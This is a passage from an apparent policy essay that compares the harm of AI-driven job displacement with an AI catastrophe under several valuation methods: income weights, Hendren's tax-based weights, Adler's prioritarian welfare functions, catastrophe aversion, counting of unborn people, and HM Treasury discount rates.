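| 0.6 | $89 billion | $45 billion | $17 billion |
| 1.0 | $124 billion | $49 billion | $11 billion |
| 1.25 | $145 billion | $49 billion | $9 billion |
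| 1.4 | $159 billion | $49 billion | $8 billion |
| 2.0 | $215 billion | $46 billion | $4 billion |

For workers who earned $50,000, displacement is the larger harm whenever the exponent is above about 0.84. Nearly all the British estimates are higher, although Freeman and Groom note that studies of foreign aid sometimes find values below 1. For the two better-paid groups, the catastrophe is the larger harm at every exponent in the table. The choice between 1.25 and 1.4, which takes up much of the argument, does not change the ranking in any column.

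In 2023, all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis and the two most recent editors of its journal wrote to OIRA opposing the proposed weights. The signers included Harberger, Cordes and Lisa Robinson, who led the study of 24 Obama-era rules. Their letter is strong evidence that the weights were far from standard American practice, and that an agency relying on them would have had trouble finding experienced practitioners to defend it.

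It is weaker evidence that the weights were wrong. Sunstein and the law professor Zachary Liscow defended them in 2024. McKenney points out that economists have described such weights since at least the 1950s, and that the World Bank and British officials have used them. The disagreement is mostly about whether analysts or elected officials should make the ethical judgement, and experience in estimating costs and benefits does not settle that.

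### Counting every dollar equally

Supporters of weights reply that the usual total also uses weights, all equal to 1. For this reason, OMB's draft called it "traditionally weighted", as McKenney notes.

In the displacement case, if the exponent of 1.4 is right, a dollar adds about seven times as much to the well-being of a worker on $50,000 as to that of a household on $200,000. Analysts who give both dollars a weight of 1, as is usual, therefore treat a unit of the household's well-being as about seven times as important as a unit of the worker's, even if they don't intend to.

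The reply depends on comparing well-being between people, and Viscusi doubts that economists can do this. A person's choices between gambles can show how quickly their satisfaction levels off as income rises. But the choices would look the same if every level of satisfaction were doubled, so they cannot show whether one person gets more satisfaction than another. A rich person who enjoys money intensely might gain more from an extra dollar than a poorer person would.

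That is true of individuals, but it is less of a problem for large groups. For equal dollars to mean equal well-being, households on $200,000 would have to be, on average, seven times better at turning money into well-being than workers on $50,000, and an analyst has no reason to think they are. Assuming no difference at all may also be wrong, but it is a smaller error than assuming a sevenfold one. The objection therefore supports a modest exponent more than it supports an exponent of zero.

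Viscusi also thinks the weights reflected the preferences of Joe Biden's budget office rather than society's. Biden had promised not to raise taxes on households with incomes below $400,000. The formula counts a dollar for a household at that income as equal to less than 10 cents for a median household. Viscusi asks why, if the government believed this, it did not tax such households far more heavily.

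### Weights inferred from tax schedules

A government might believe that an extra dollar matters little to a rich household and still keep taxes moderate, because higher taxes discourage people from earning and so raise less revenue than they appear to. In *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020), the economist Nathaniel Hendren uses this effect to build a different set of weights.

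Hendren asks what it costs the government to give someone at each income level an extra dollar through the tax schedule. Giving a dollar to poorer people costs more than a dollar, because larger benefits at low incomes lead some people to earn less and pay less tax. Cutting rich people's taxes by a dollar costs less than a dollar, because they respond by earning more. Using American tax returns from 2012, Hendren estimates that the government could turn one dollar of benefit to the poor into roughly $1.50 to $2 of benefit to the rich. A gain to the poor should therefore count for about 1.5 to 2 times as much as the same gain to the rich.

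These weights have two interpretations. The first is that they are the weights that would make the existing tax schedule optimal, in which case they reflect what society values only if politicians chose the schedule with that in mind. The second is that they extend the Kaldor-Hicks test to a world where compensation is costly. A rule passes if the government could combine it with a realistic tax change and leave people at every income level better off. This second interpretation doesn't depend on how much anyone enjoys a dollar, so it avoids Viscusi's doubts about comparing people, but it does require good estimates of how people respond to taxes.

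Hendren's weights are much flatter than OMB's, which differ by a factor of seven between incomes of $50,000 and $200,000. Suppose a dollar counts as 1.2 for the displaced workers and 0.6 for the households that gain, at the top of Hendren's range. The workers' loss is then $120 billion, the gain is $42 billion, and the net loss is $78 billion. That is more than double the unweighted figure but less than the $110 billion for the catastrophe. For workers on $50,000, the ranking therefore depends on whether the weights measure lost well-being, as OMB's do, or the cost of making up the loss through taxes, as Hendren's do. Displacement ranks first under OMB's weights, and the catastrophe ranks first under Hendren's.

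Viscusi suggests a third source of weights. If agencies reported gains and losses for standard income groups, economists could work out which weights governments had implicitly used when they adopted some rules and rejected others. Agencies have hardly ever published those figures.

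## Using a welfare function that gives priority to the worse off

Even with income weights, an analysis uses different rules to value lost pay and lost lives, because it still values deaths using the value of a statistical life (VSL). A social welfare function measures both by their effect on lifetime well-being, which an early death lowers more than a layoff does.

Prioritarianism is the view that an equal gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Utilitarians add up well-being without this priority. Prioritarianism also goes further than income weights, which adjust only for the fact that an extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being as their income rises.

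In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being*, Adler (2025), a law professor at Duke University, applies both views to rules that reduce the risk of death. He prefers the prioritarian view. When he wrote the book, he knew of no government that had used a social welfare function directly.

### Calculating the score

The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe each person's life under each possible outcome of a rule, including how long they live and their income in each year.
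2. Convert each life into one number, w, for lifetime well-being.
3. Transform each w with a formula that gives more weight to changes at low levels.
4. Add up the results for everyone, allowing for the probability of each outcome.

The usual formula is

score = sum of w^(1 − γ) ÷ (1 − γ), or the sum of log w when γ is 1

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how much priority the worse off get. When γ is 0, the score is simply total well-being. When γ is 1, a small gain counts twice as much for someone whose life is half as good, and when γ is 2, it counts four times as much.

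The analyst can apply probabilities before or after step 3. In the ex post version, the analyst transforms everyone's well-being in each outcome and then averages over the outcomes. This evaluates how people's lives turn out. In the ex ante version, the analyst averages each person's well-being over the outcomes and then transforms that average, which evaluates their prospects before anyone knows what will happen.

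### One death compared with one displacement

Suppose displacement lowers a worker's lifetime well-being from 70 units to 66, and death in mid-life lowers another person's from 80 to 40. The losses are 4 and 40 units, so an unweighted sum counts one death as much as 10 displacements.

With γ at 1 in the ex post version, the death counts as log 80 − log 40, or 0.693, and the displacement as log 70 − log 66, or 0.0588. One death now equals about 11.8 displacements.

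In the ex ante version, everyone shares a small risk of death. A person with a 1-in-36,000 chance of falling from 80 to 40 has an expected well-being of 79.999. At that level, each unit of well-being is weighted at 1/80, so one expected death counts as 40/80, or 0.5. If the analyst knows in advance which workers will lose their jobs, each displacement still counts as 0.0588, and one death equals about 8.5 displacements.

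| | Units lost | Average weight per unit, ex post | Average weight per unit, ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced worker | 4 | 0.0147 | 0.0147 |
| Person killed | 40 | 0.0173 | 0.0125 |
| One death equals | 10 displacements | 11.8 displacements | 8.5 displacements |

The two versions move in opposite directions because one measures how well off people are by how their lives turn out, and the other by their prospects. The people who die end with 40 units, which makes them worse off than the workers, who have 66. But their prospects were better than the workers', because almost everyone at risk will survive and have 80.

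The ex ante result also depends on what the analyst knows. If nobody could tell which workers would lose their jobs, each displacement would count as about 0.0571 (4/70) instead of 0.0588, and one death would equal 8.75 displacements. An agency that identified the workers would therefore increase the measured harm by about 3 percent, even though no one's outcome would change.

These differences are small compared with the effect of switching from dollars to welfare units. The 9,167 expected deaths in the catastrophe case count as 92,000 displacements in a plain total, 108,000 ex post and 78,000 ex ante. The displacement case has a million displaced workers, so its harm would be much larger in all three calculations, unless gains to other households offset most of the workers' loss. In dollars, by contrast, a death at $12 million counts as 120 displacements at $100,000 each.

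The gap comes from the invented numbers. If a unit is roughly one good year of life, losing a job in the example is as bad as losing four such years, while the dollar figures imply about four months. An analyst therefore has to justify the scale of well-being before considering γ.

### A simulation by age and income

Adler builds such a scale from income. A year's well-being is the natural logarithm of that year's income in thousands of dollars, and lifetime well-being is the sum over all the years a person lives. A year on $1,000, roughly the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, adds nothing. A year on $50,000 adds 3.9 units, and a year on $100,000 adds 4.6.

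The simulation divides the affected population into 25 equal groups, one for each combination of five ages from 20 to 60 and five income levels. Average incomes after taxes and benefits run from about $22,000 in the lowest fifth to $135,000 in the highest, adjusted for how income rises and falls with age. The simulation uses survival chances from American life tables, with longer lives for richer people.

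For each group, Adler calculates the social value of risk reduction, which is how much the total score rises per unit of reduction in a person's risk of dying this year. If the score is a plain total of well-being, this value equals the person's expected lifetime well-being if they survive the year, minus their lifetime well-being if they die now. The ex post prioritarian value is the same difference calculated with transformed lifetime well-being.

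The table compares these values with each group's VSL under the same assumptions. All figures are multiples of the value for a low-income 60-year-old.

| Person | Own VSL | Plain total | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 20, lowest fifth | 0.9 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 12.2 |
| Age 20, highest fifth | 10.5 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Age 40, lowest fifth | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Age 40, highest fifth | 25.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
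| Age 60, lowest fifth | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Age 60, highest fifth | 12.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

An unweighted sum of well-being favours saving richer people, because an extra year at a higher income adds more well-being on the scale used. Adler calls this result unwelcome. The advantage for richer people almost disappears when the priority parameter γ is 1, and it reverses when γ is 2.

Giving priority to the worse off does not always remove this preference. Suppose two people of the same age have had equally good lives so far, but one can expect a better future. Both would have the same lifetime well-being if they died now, so saving the one with the better future produces the better result for any value of γ. The preference fades in the simulation only because the richer groups have also had better lives so far.

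All the welfare functions in the table favour the young, and giving priority to the worse off strengthens this, because a 20-year-old who dies has had less life than a 60-year-old as well as losing more years. Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) studied this pattern in an earlier lifetime model in *Fair innings?*, named after the idea that younger people have a stronger claim to extra years because they have not yet had their fair share.

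This could surprise readers of Duke Law's *A more ethical approach to valuing government policies* (2026), which lists the elderly among the people whose safety cost-benefit analysis can misvalue. In the simulation, the VSL method places a relatively high value on older people's safety. At low incomes, it values a 60-year-old's safety slightly more than a 20-year-old's, while the prioritarian method values it at most a fifth as much.

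### How the results depart from the VSL

A person's VSL equals the value of their safety when well-being is simply added up across people, divided by the well-being an extra dollar would bring them. Rich people have a high VSL partly because their years are better, but mainly because an extra dollar adds less to their well-being. In the simulation, the VSL therefore ranges from about $1.4 million for a 20-year-old in the lowest fifth to $37 million for a 40-year-old in the highest.

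Hammitt and Treich (2021), in *Fatality Risk Regulation*, point out that the VSL rises with a person's existing risk of death as well as their wealth. Money is less useful to people who may not live to spend it, so they will give up more of it for safety. On Adler's formula, someone with a 50 percent chance of dying this year has twice the VSL of someone with almost no risk. The plain-total and ex post values do not change with this year's risk. The difference is negligible for a 1-in-36,000 risk, but it could matter for policies aimed at a likely catastrophe. The paper became *Prioritarianism and Fatality Risk Regulation* (2022), a chapter in *Prioritarianism in Practice*.

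The average VSL in the simulation is about $9.6 million. Adler considers a rule that cuts the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 on average. The table gives the highest acceptable cost per person under each method when everyone pays the same amount.

| Who becomes safer | Own VSL | Average VSL | Plain total | Ex post, γ = 1 | Ex post, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | $96 | $96 | $50 | $65 | $94 |
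| The youngest group | $55 | $96 | $72 | $118 | $223 |
| The oldest group | $64 | $96 | $27 | $24 | $20 |
| The lowest-income group | $23 | $96 | $36 | $63 | $118 |
| The highest-income group | $270 | $96 | $68 | $66 | $67 |

The top row is the closest to an AI catastrophe, and the acceptable cost there is lower under the welfare functions than under the VSL. Equal payments reduce the well-being of the poor the most, which an unweighted total doesn't reflect. The acceptable cost rises with γ because greater safety helps people in the outcome where their lives would be worst, because they would die early, while they bear the cost in outcomes where they survive.

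A safety rule that removed the whole 1-in-36,000 risk for $60 billion, or $182 each, would pass easily with the average VSL, fail with the plain total and almost exactly break even with γ at 1. Scaling up the top row gives highest acceptable costs of about $267, $139 and $181 respectively. If people instead paid in proportion to their incomes, the limits would be about $203 for the plain total and $292 for γ at 1, and the rule would pass in both cases. A regulator who uses a welfare function therefore has to know who will pay.

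### The two worked cases on the same scale

An analyst can apply Adler's income scale to the displacement and catastrophe cases with a few simplifying assumptions. Everyone would normally live to 80 on a constant income. Each displaced worker earns $50,000 and loses $5,000 a year for 20 years. Without discounting, this loss is 2.1 units out of a lifetime total of 313, equivalent to about half a year of life. The $70 billion goes in small amounts to households with incomes of $200,000. The catastrophe kills equal numbers of people with incomes of $50,000, $100,000 and $200,000, all at age 40.

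| Method | Net harm from displacement, as a share of the harm from the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Plain total | 104 percent |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 93 percent |
| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 129 percent |
| Ex post, γ = 2 | 78 percent |
| Ex ante, γ = 2 | 156 percent |

Displacement and the catastrophe are almost equally harmful in the plain total, so their ranking depends on the version used. The catastrophe is worse in the ex post version, and displacement is worse in the ex ante version. As with income weights, the workers' pay matters more than the choice of version. If they earned $100,000 and lost the same amount, displacement would be 40 percent as harmful as the catastrophe in the plain total and less than half as harmful in every other row.

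A real catastrophe would also kill people of all ages. If the victims' ages were spread evenly from birth to 80, the plain total and the ex ante results would stay the same, because the average victim would still lose 40 years. The catastrophe's ex post harm with γ at 1 would rise by 44 percent, because people who die young have had little life. Displacement would then be 65 percent as harmful as the catastrophe.

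With γ at 2, the weight on a death rises so steeply at the youngest ages that a few infant deaths could dominate the ex post total. The simulation avoids this by starting at age 20, and Adler considers infant deaths separately. An analyst who applied the formula to a whole population would also have to separate them, or the total would mostly reflect those deaths.

### Judging prospects or results

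The ex ante version can choose a policy that is worse in every outcome. Adler gives an example with two people. Under one policy, a coin toss decides which of them has a life worth 70 and which a life worth 30. Under the other, both have slightly less than 50, say 49. The ex ante version chooses the coin toss because each person's expected value is 50. But however the coin lands, one person will have 70 and the other 30, and with γ at 1 the formula ranks that result below 49 each.

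Adler considers this a decisive objection. Suppose the government could consult an adviser who shared its values and already knew how the coin would land. The adviser would recommend 49 each whether it landed heads or tails. A government that can work this out in advance has no good reason to choose the coin toss.

The ex post version has the opposite problem, because it can reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. An AI system might raise everyone's lifetime well-being from 80 to 80.5 but give each person a 1 percent chance of an early death that leaves them with 40 instead. Everyone's expected well-being rises to 80.095, so the system is an improvement under both utilitarianism and the ex ante version. The ex post version with γ at 1 rejects it, because a fall from 80 to 40 counts more than 100 times as much as a gain of half a unit.

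Adler replies that everyone's prospects improve only because nobody knows who will die. If the risks are independent, about one person in 100 will certainly lose half a lifetime, and an official who knew who they were might well refuse the bargain. On this view, their loss matters no less when nobody knows who they are. Adler admits that this is probably a minority position among people who study social welfare functions.

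The reply is less convincing if everyone would live or die together. Nobody would be worse off than anyone else, so a concern for fair shares could not explain why the government should reject the system. Under another prioritarian formula, based on the equally distributed equivalent, the government should accept the bargain in that situation. Adler still objects that good average prospects can come from a small chance of an enormous gain, in which case everyone will almost certainly be worse off.

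In the catastrophe case, four-ninths of the population survive, so the victims end up much worse off than the survivors. This makes the ex post version easier to defend there than in the extinction case. The ex post version also has a practical advantage, because its result does not depend on whether the analyst can identify the losers in advance.

Some readers will conclude that the plain total is better than either version. It never ranks a policy above one that is better in every outcome, and it always ranks a policy higher if it improves everyone's expected well-being. Adler shows that no prioritarian formula can pass both tests, nor can any other function that always ranks an outcome higher when a gap between two people narrows and total well-being stays the same. The plain total passes them only because it does not depend on how well-being is shared. Whether that is acceptable depends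 on how much one cares about inequality.

### Choosing the amount of priority

Nobody has established a correct value for γ. Adler uses 1 and 2 as illustrations. The choice has a large effect at high values, as the examples of the worker and the person killed in mid-life show. The last column, from Adler's simulation, gives the minimum share of a dollar that must reach someone on a middle income to justify taking the dollar from someone in the highest fifth.

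| γ | One death in displacements, ex post | One death in displacements, ex ante | Share of the dollar that must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 31 percent |
| 0.5 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 27 percent |
| 1 | 11.8 | 8.5 | 23 percent |
| 2 | 14.4 | 7.2 | 18 percent |
| 5 | 33.1 | 4.4 | 8 percent |

People who would not take a dollar from a rich person to give 8 cents to someone on a middle income, with the other 92 cents wasted, have a reason to reject a γ of 5. Questions like this can narrow the range of values for γ, but they will not produce one that everyone accepts.

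Evidence on the elasticity of marginal utility does not help much in deciding how much priority to give the worse off. Saving and insurance choices show only how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. How much one person's well-being should count compared with another's is an ethical question. Tax schedules may reflect both the declining value of money and a judgment on that ethical question, but economists cannot easily separate the two.

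The two settings also overlap in their effects. On Adler's scale, a dollar adds 4 times as much well-being for someone on $50,000 as for someone on $200,000. If both people live equally long, priority raises this ratio to 5.4 when γ is 1 and 7.3 when γ is 2. The weights in OMB's 2023 guidance gave a ratio of about 7 without any priority for the worse off. An analyst who combined OMB's elasticity of 1.4 with a γ of 2 would favour poorer people considerably more than either method does alone.

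The result also depends on where the analyst sets the scale's zero point. If the analyst moved it up by 20 units, the worker would fall from 50 to 46 and the person killed from 60 to 20. The losses would still be 4 and 40, but with γ at 1, one death would equal 13.2 displacements ex post and 8.0 ex ante. A modest change in γ would shift the result by about as much. Adler sets zero at a life spent entirely on $1,000 a year, which is a reasonable choice but clearly not the only one.

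An agency could publish results for γ at 0, 1 and 2 with a fixed zero point. If two harms rank the same way at all three values, officials do not need to agree on how much priority to give the worse off.

### Many possible rankings and limited data

Another criticism is that this framework is too flexible to guide anyone. It allows utilitarian rankings, prioritarian rankings and rankings based only on bringing people up to a minimum. It also allows well-being to mean happiness, getting what one wants or having things that are good for anyone. Nobody can show that such a broad family of approaches is better than cost-benefit analysis, because they rank policies differently.

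That is a fair objection to the family as a whole, but not to a specific version. Adler recommends the ex post prioritarian version and gives reasons for it, though the value of γ remains open. Conventional analysis also requires choices, such as whether to use one VSL for everyone, and they can change a result just as much. An agency might try several versions and publish the one that supports its rule. Choosing the version before seeing any results would prevent this.

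Agencies also lack much of the data they would need on lifetime incomes and survival chances for each affected group. Adler's formulas reduce the work by letting analysts leave out everyone whose prospects stay the same and estimate each group's prospects separately, without listing every combination of individual outcomes. The simulation needed little more than life tables and income statistics.

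The data on past lives are probably good enough for AI cases. Life tables show how many years a catastrophe would take from people of each age, and studies of mass layoffs show how earnings fall year by year. The weak point is the baseline, because the score depends on how long and how well people would otherwise live. If AI will cure common diseases or make most people much richer, an early death is a greater loss than today's tables imply. If it will push down wages across whole occupations, the workers in the displacement case would have had worse careers even without losing their jobs.

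An agency that cannot do all this cannot count on getting the same answer from income weights. Adler says that suitable weights can approximate the plain total when a rule changes people's lives only slightly, but no set of weights can approximate ex post prioritarianism. A weight based on a person's current circumstances is the same whether a dollar is lost in an outcome where that person lives to 80 or in one where they die at 40.

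## Whether deaths that come together, and people never born, count differently

Every method so far counts the catastrophe's 9,167 expected deaths the same whether they come in one event or one at a time. That is about three months of American road deaths. Many people feel that a single event that kills a million people is worse than a million accidents that each kill one.

### Adding up individual scores

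Suppose a million people each face a 1 percent risk of death. If the risks are independent, about 10,000 of them will die. If the risk comes from a single event, there is a 1 percent chance that all million die and a 99 percent chance that nobody does. Each person's risk is the same either way, and so is the expected cost, which is $120 billion at a VSL of $12 million.

Income weights and the welfare functions in the last section do not change this. They all add up a figure for each person, and the expected value of a sum does not depend on how closely its parts are linked.

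This covers only the deaths. A mass disaster also harms the survivors, and an analyst can add those losses under any method. If each of the 147 million survivors in the catastrophe case lost $500,000 of lifetime income, the total would be $73 trillion. Multiplied by 1 in 20,000, that loss adds $3.7 billion to the $110 billion, so survivors' losses would have to be far larger to change the comparison much.

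### Keeney's two lotteries

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980) that aversion to catastrophes conflicts with the common aim of sharing risk equally. Suppose two people face one of two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both die or both live. In the second, one named person is certain to die and the other to live. Both lotteries have an expected toll of one death.

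Someone who wants to share risk equally prefers the first lottery, because each person has a 50 percent chance of dying. Someone who is averse to catastrophes prefers the second, because it cannot kill both. If u(n) is the value a government gives to an outcome with n deaths, the first preference means that

½u(0) + ½u(2) > u(1)

and the second means the opposite. No government can satisfy both if it judges outcomes only by the number of deaths.

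The assumption about numbers matters when we add a third lottery, in which a coin toss decides which of the two people dies. Someone who wants the risk to be equal and also wants to rule out both people dying would like this lottery best. Keeney's framework treats it the same as the second lottery, because exactly one person dies in each. But a regulator of AI seldom has this third option, since no rule can turn a shared risk of disaster into a fair draw between individuals.

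### Why a shared fate can count for less

In *Assessing Risky Social Situations* (2010), the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed a welfare function that does distinguish shared from scattered deaths. It uses the equally distributed equivalent, the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For two people with well-being of 80 and 40, and γ at 1, it is the square root of 80 × 40, or 56.6, which is below their average of 60 because the formula counts inequality as a loss. The analyst calculates this figure for each possible outcome, then averages the results, weighted by probability.

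The table applies four methods to the three lotteries, assuming that death lowers a person's well-being from 80 to 40. Each figure is the level of well-being that, if everyone were certain to have it, would be exactly as good as the lottery according to that method.

| Method | Both die or neither does | A named person dies | A coin toss picks who dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain total | 60 | 60 | 60 |
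| Ex ante, γ = 1 | 60 | 56.6 | 60 |
| Ex post, γ = 1 | 56.6 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| Equally distributed equivalent, γ = 1 | 60 | 56.6 | 56.6 |

Fleurbaey's method therefore favours the lottery that might kill both people. The same thing happens when a whole population faces a small risk, p, of falling from 80 to 40:

all together: (1 − p) × 80 + p × 40 = 80 − 40p

scattered: 80^(1 − p) × 40^p ≈ 80 − 55.5p

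Scattered deaths count about 1.4 times as much as deaths that all come together, because they leave some people much worse off than others.

The gap is smaller in the catastrophe case, where four-ninths of the population survive and inequality is severe. Scattered deaths would count about 1.2 times as much as the same expected number in the catastrophe. This is enough to reverse the ranking of displacement and the catastrophe. On the income scale in the last section, displacement was 93 percent as harmful as the catastrophe under the ex post version with γ at 1, but it is 112 percent as harmful with the equally distributed equivalent.

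Fleurbaey derives the method from two principles. First, if everyone faces the same risk and will share the same fate, the government should respect what they would all choose, because no outcome contains any inequality. Second, if one policy leads to a better distribution than another in every outcome, it is the better policy. The ordinary ex post version violates the first principle, and the ex ante version violates the second. When fates will differ, Fleurbaey, like Adler, gives less weight to unanimous agreement.

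The method is hard to accept where the stakes are highest, because it rates a 1 percent chance that everyone dies as better than the certain death of 1 percent of people, even though the first could end humanity.

The method also makes the result depend on people whom the policy does not affect. If the analyst includes the other 8 billion people in the world, who are safe and also at 80, the catastrophe in the United States becomes a local disaster that leaves its victims far worse off than nearly everyone else. The difference between scattered deaths and the catastrophe then falls from 20 percent to less than 1 percent, even though nothing has changed for any American. An analyst who uses this method has to decide whose well-being to count, and could in principle have to include people who died centuries ago.

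### Limits on large accidents

Safety regulators, by contrast, often plot the yearly frequency of accidents (F) against the number of people killed (N) and set limits that become stricter as N rises.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this limit to other death tolls by requiring an accident with ten times as many deaths to be ten times as rare.

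The Netherlands long used a steeper guideline for sites that handle dangerous substances. It set the maximum yearly chance of an accident killing at least 10 people at 1 in 100,000, and of one killing at least 100 people at 1 in 10 million. An accident that killed ten times as many people had to be a hundred times as rare, which shows an aversion to catastrophes.

Limits like these can favour the more dangerous site. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-125,000 yearly chance of killing 10 people, and another has a 1-in-5-million chance of killing 100. Only the first plant meets the Dutch guideline, even though it has four times as many expected deaths. Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander showed in 1997 that judging whether risks are tolerable by such limits can lead to inconsistent decisions.

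Nobody designed these limits for AI, and they do not make sense when applied to it. For an event that kills 183 million people, the British limit would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 18 billion, and the Dutch limit about 1 in 34 billion billion. No developer could show that the risk is that low, so the limits would in effect ban anything that might conceivably cause such an event.

### Whether the public is averse to catastrophes

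*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2017), a review of the research by Christoph Rheinberger and Nicolas Treich, found more evidence against than for the claim that the public dreads large accidents more than small ones when the total number of deaths is the same. One defence of strict limits relies on this claim.

In 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the options by the number of deaths, 78 percent preferred to risk a larger disaster, with a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths and a one-third chance of none, rather than accept 400 certain deaths. When they described the same options by the number of people saved, 72 percent chose the certain option. Answers that change this much with the wording are weak evidence for any attitude to catastrophes.

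Transport surveys are closer to regulation. Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes reported in 1995 that people valued preventing deaths on the London Underground more than preventing deaths on the roads. Passengers' lack of control seemed to matter more than the possibility of a large accident, which did not explain the difference.

Large accidents attract more news coverage and political attention, and they may reveal that a technology is less safe than people thought. An analyst can count these effects when they occur, for instance if an accident would make people abandon a useful product. But they do not justify giving each death more weight when others die at the same time.

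### People who would never be born

Extinction differs from other disasters because it also prevents every later life. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of people and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time.

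Neither the VSL nor the welfare functions described so far count the loss of people who are never born, because a person who exists in only one of the outcomes has no gain or loss to measure. At the same probability, the VSL estimate for extinction is therefore only 1.8 times the estimate for the catastrophe case, since extinction would kill 330 million Americans and the catastrophe 183 million.

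One chapter of Adler's book extends the framework to people who exist in some outcomes but not others. One established method sets a critical level of lifetime well-being, c, so that an extra person with lifetime well-being w adds w − c to a plain total. Any life worth living raises the total if c is zero, but only lives above c do if it is higher.

Suppose an ordinary life is worth 80 units, and each living American would lose an average of 40 to extinction. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year. The table shows the factor by which the harm of extinction grows if we count future births at that rate, without discounting them.

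| Critical level | Births over 100 years | Births over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 23 times |
| 40 | 2.1 times | 12 times |
| 60 | 1.5 times | 6.5 times |
| 80 | No change | No change |

Every critical level has implications that are hard to accept. At zero, a large enough population with lives barely worth living ranks above a smaller one in which everyone flourishes, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. A higher level avoids this, but then adding people whose lives are worth living can lower the total. Some philosophers reject the exercise because they think failing to create someone harms nobody.

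The omission matters less in the catastrophe case because 147 million Americans survive, about as many as lived in the country in the late 1940s, and they could have children.

Discounting limits the effect of future births even when an analyst counts them. At a critical level of 40, each missing life counts as much as a death, or $12 million, so the births lost each year would be worth $43 trillion. At a constant discount rate of 3 percent, all the births lost from next year onwards have a present value of $1,440 trillion, compared with $3,960 trillion for the Americans killed. At 7 percent, they come to $617 trillion. Counting the unborn would raise the cost of extinction by only 16 to 36 percent.

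### What a democratic government may count

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should not give full weight to the lives of people who may never exist, because doing so could demand sacrifices that present citizens would not accept. They would start from ordinary cost-benefit analysis and add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of future generations. If each American would pay $20 for their sake to remove the risk in the catastrophe case, the benefit would rise by $6.6 billion.

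Most of the measures they propose pass without this addition because the benefit to people already alive is large enough. The addition could matter for refuges built to help a few people survive a disaster and rebuild. A refuge does little for the average taxpayer's safety, so its value lies mainly in the generations that might follow.

The public may not share Parfit's judgement. In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked survey participants to make a similar comparison between no disaster, a disaster that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the difference in how bad the two disasters were was greater than the difference between the smaller disaster and none. The share rose to about three-quarters when the researchers asked people to imagine a very good long-term future. An agency therefore cannot assume that voters want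 the unborn counted, but voters' views appear to depend on whether they have thought about the long term.

Legislators can settle by law how agencies should count future generations. The US National Environmental Policy Act describes each generation as a trustee of the environment for later ones, and a Welsh law of 2015 requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. Both laws mainly protect people who will live whatever the government decides, and neither clearly requires analysts to count the loss when people never come to exist. Without such a requirement, an agency should leave missing births out of the main total and report their number separately.

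### The catastrophe term in the British discount rate

British guidance has treated catastrophe as a reason to value the future less, since a disaster may stop later benefits from arriving. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), published in February, built the standard rate from four figures:

r = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + 1.0 × 2.0% = 3.5%

In this formula, δ is impatience, μ is the elasticity of marginal utility and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. L is the allowance for catastrophe and other unpredictable risks.

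If L were only the yearly chance of total collapse, it would imply a 63 percent chance of collapse within a century. The Treasury used L more loosely and included a small premium because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy. In their June 2026 review, Freeman and Groom describe L as an unspecified mixture of existential risk, individuals' own risk of death and the risk of obsolescence. They conclude L overstated the risk of absolute societal collapse.

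A fixed L is especially unsuitable for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of collapse were 1 percent, the country would have a 74 percent chance of lasting 30 years. A rule that cut the yearly chance to 0.9 percent would raise this to 76 percent. With L fixed, the discount rate is the same with or without the rule, so the analyst has to calculate that gain separately.

Freeman and Groom recommended keeping L at 1 percent for ordinary projects but justifying it differently, as a premium for the tendency of a project's benefits to be largest when society is already doing well. They would account for obsolescence in the estimates of benefits and leave out individuals' risk of death.

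The risk of disaster would then lower the discount rate instead of raising it. People who fear a severe slump have more reason to save, so the review subtracts 0.5 percentage points from the risk-free rate:

0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%

Freeman and Groom compared this with government bond yields, foreign guidance and a survey, then rounded the risk-free rate up to 2 percent. Adding the 1 percent premium gives 3 percent.

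For projects that pay off mainly in a disaster, they recommended replacing the premium with a deduction of 0.5 points, which gives a total discount rate of 1.5 percent. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. An AI safety rule could plausibly qualify for the same reason. The rates also fall over longer periods, so £100 due in a century would be worth about £8 today for an ordinary project and £34 for one that protects against disaster.

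The effect on deaths is less obvious, because the February guidance discounted health and life at 1.5 percent, and L made up two-thirds of that rate. The review would abolish the separate rate. Analysts would value health in money each year and discount it like anything else, and Freeman and Groom suggest that the value could grow by about 2 percent a year by default. The table applies each approach to deaths that would happen in 30 years and are valued at $110 billion at today's values.

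| Approach | Present value |
|---|---|
| February 2026 guidance, health rate of 1.5 percent | $70 billion |
| Review, 3 percent rate with values growing 2 percent a year | $82 billion |
| Review, 1.5 percent rate with values growing 2 percent a year | $127 billion |

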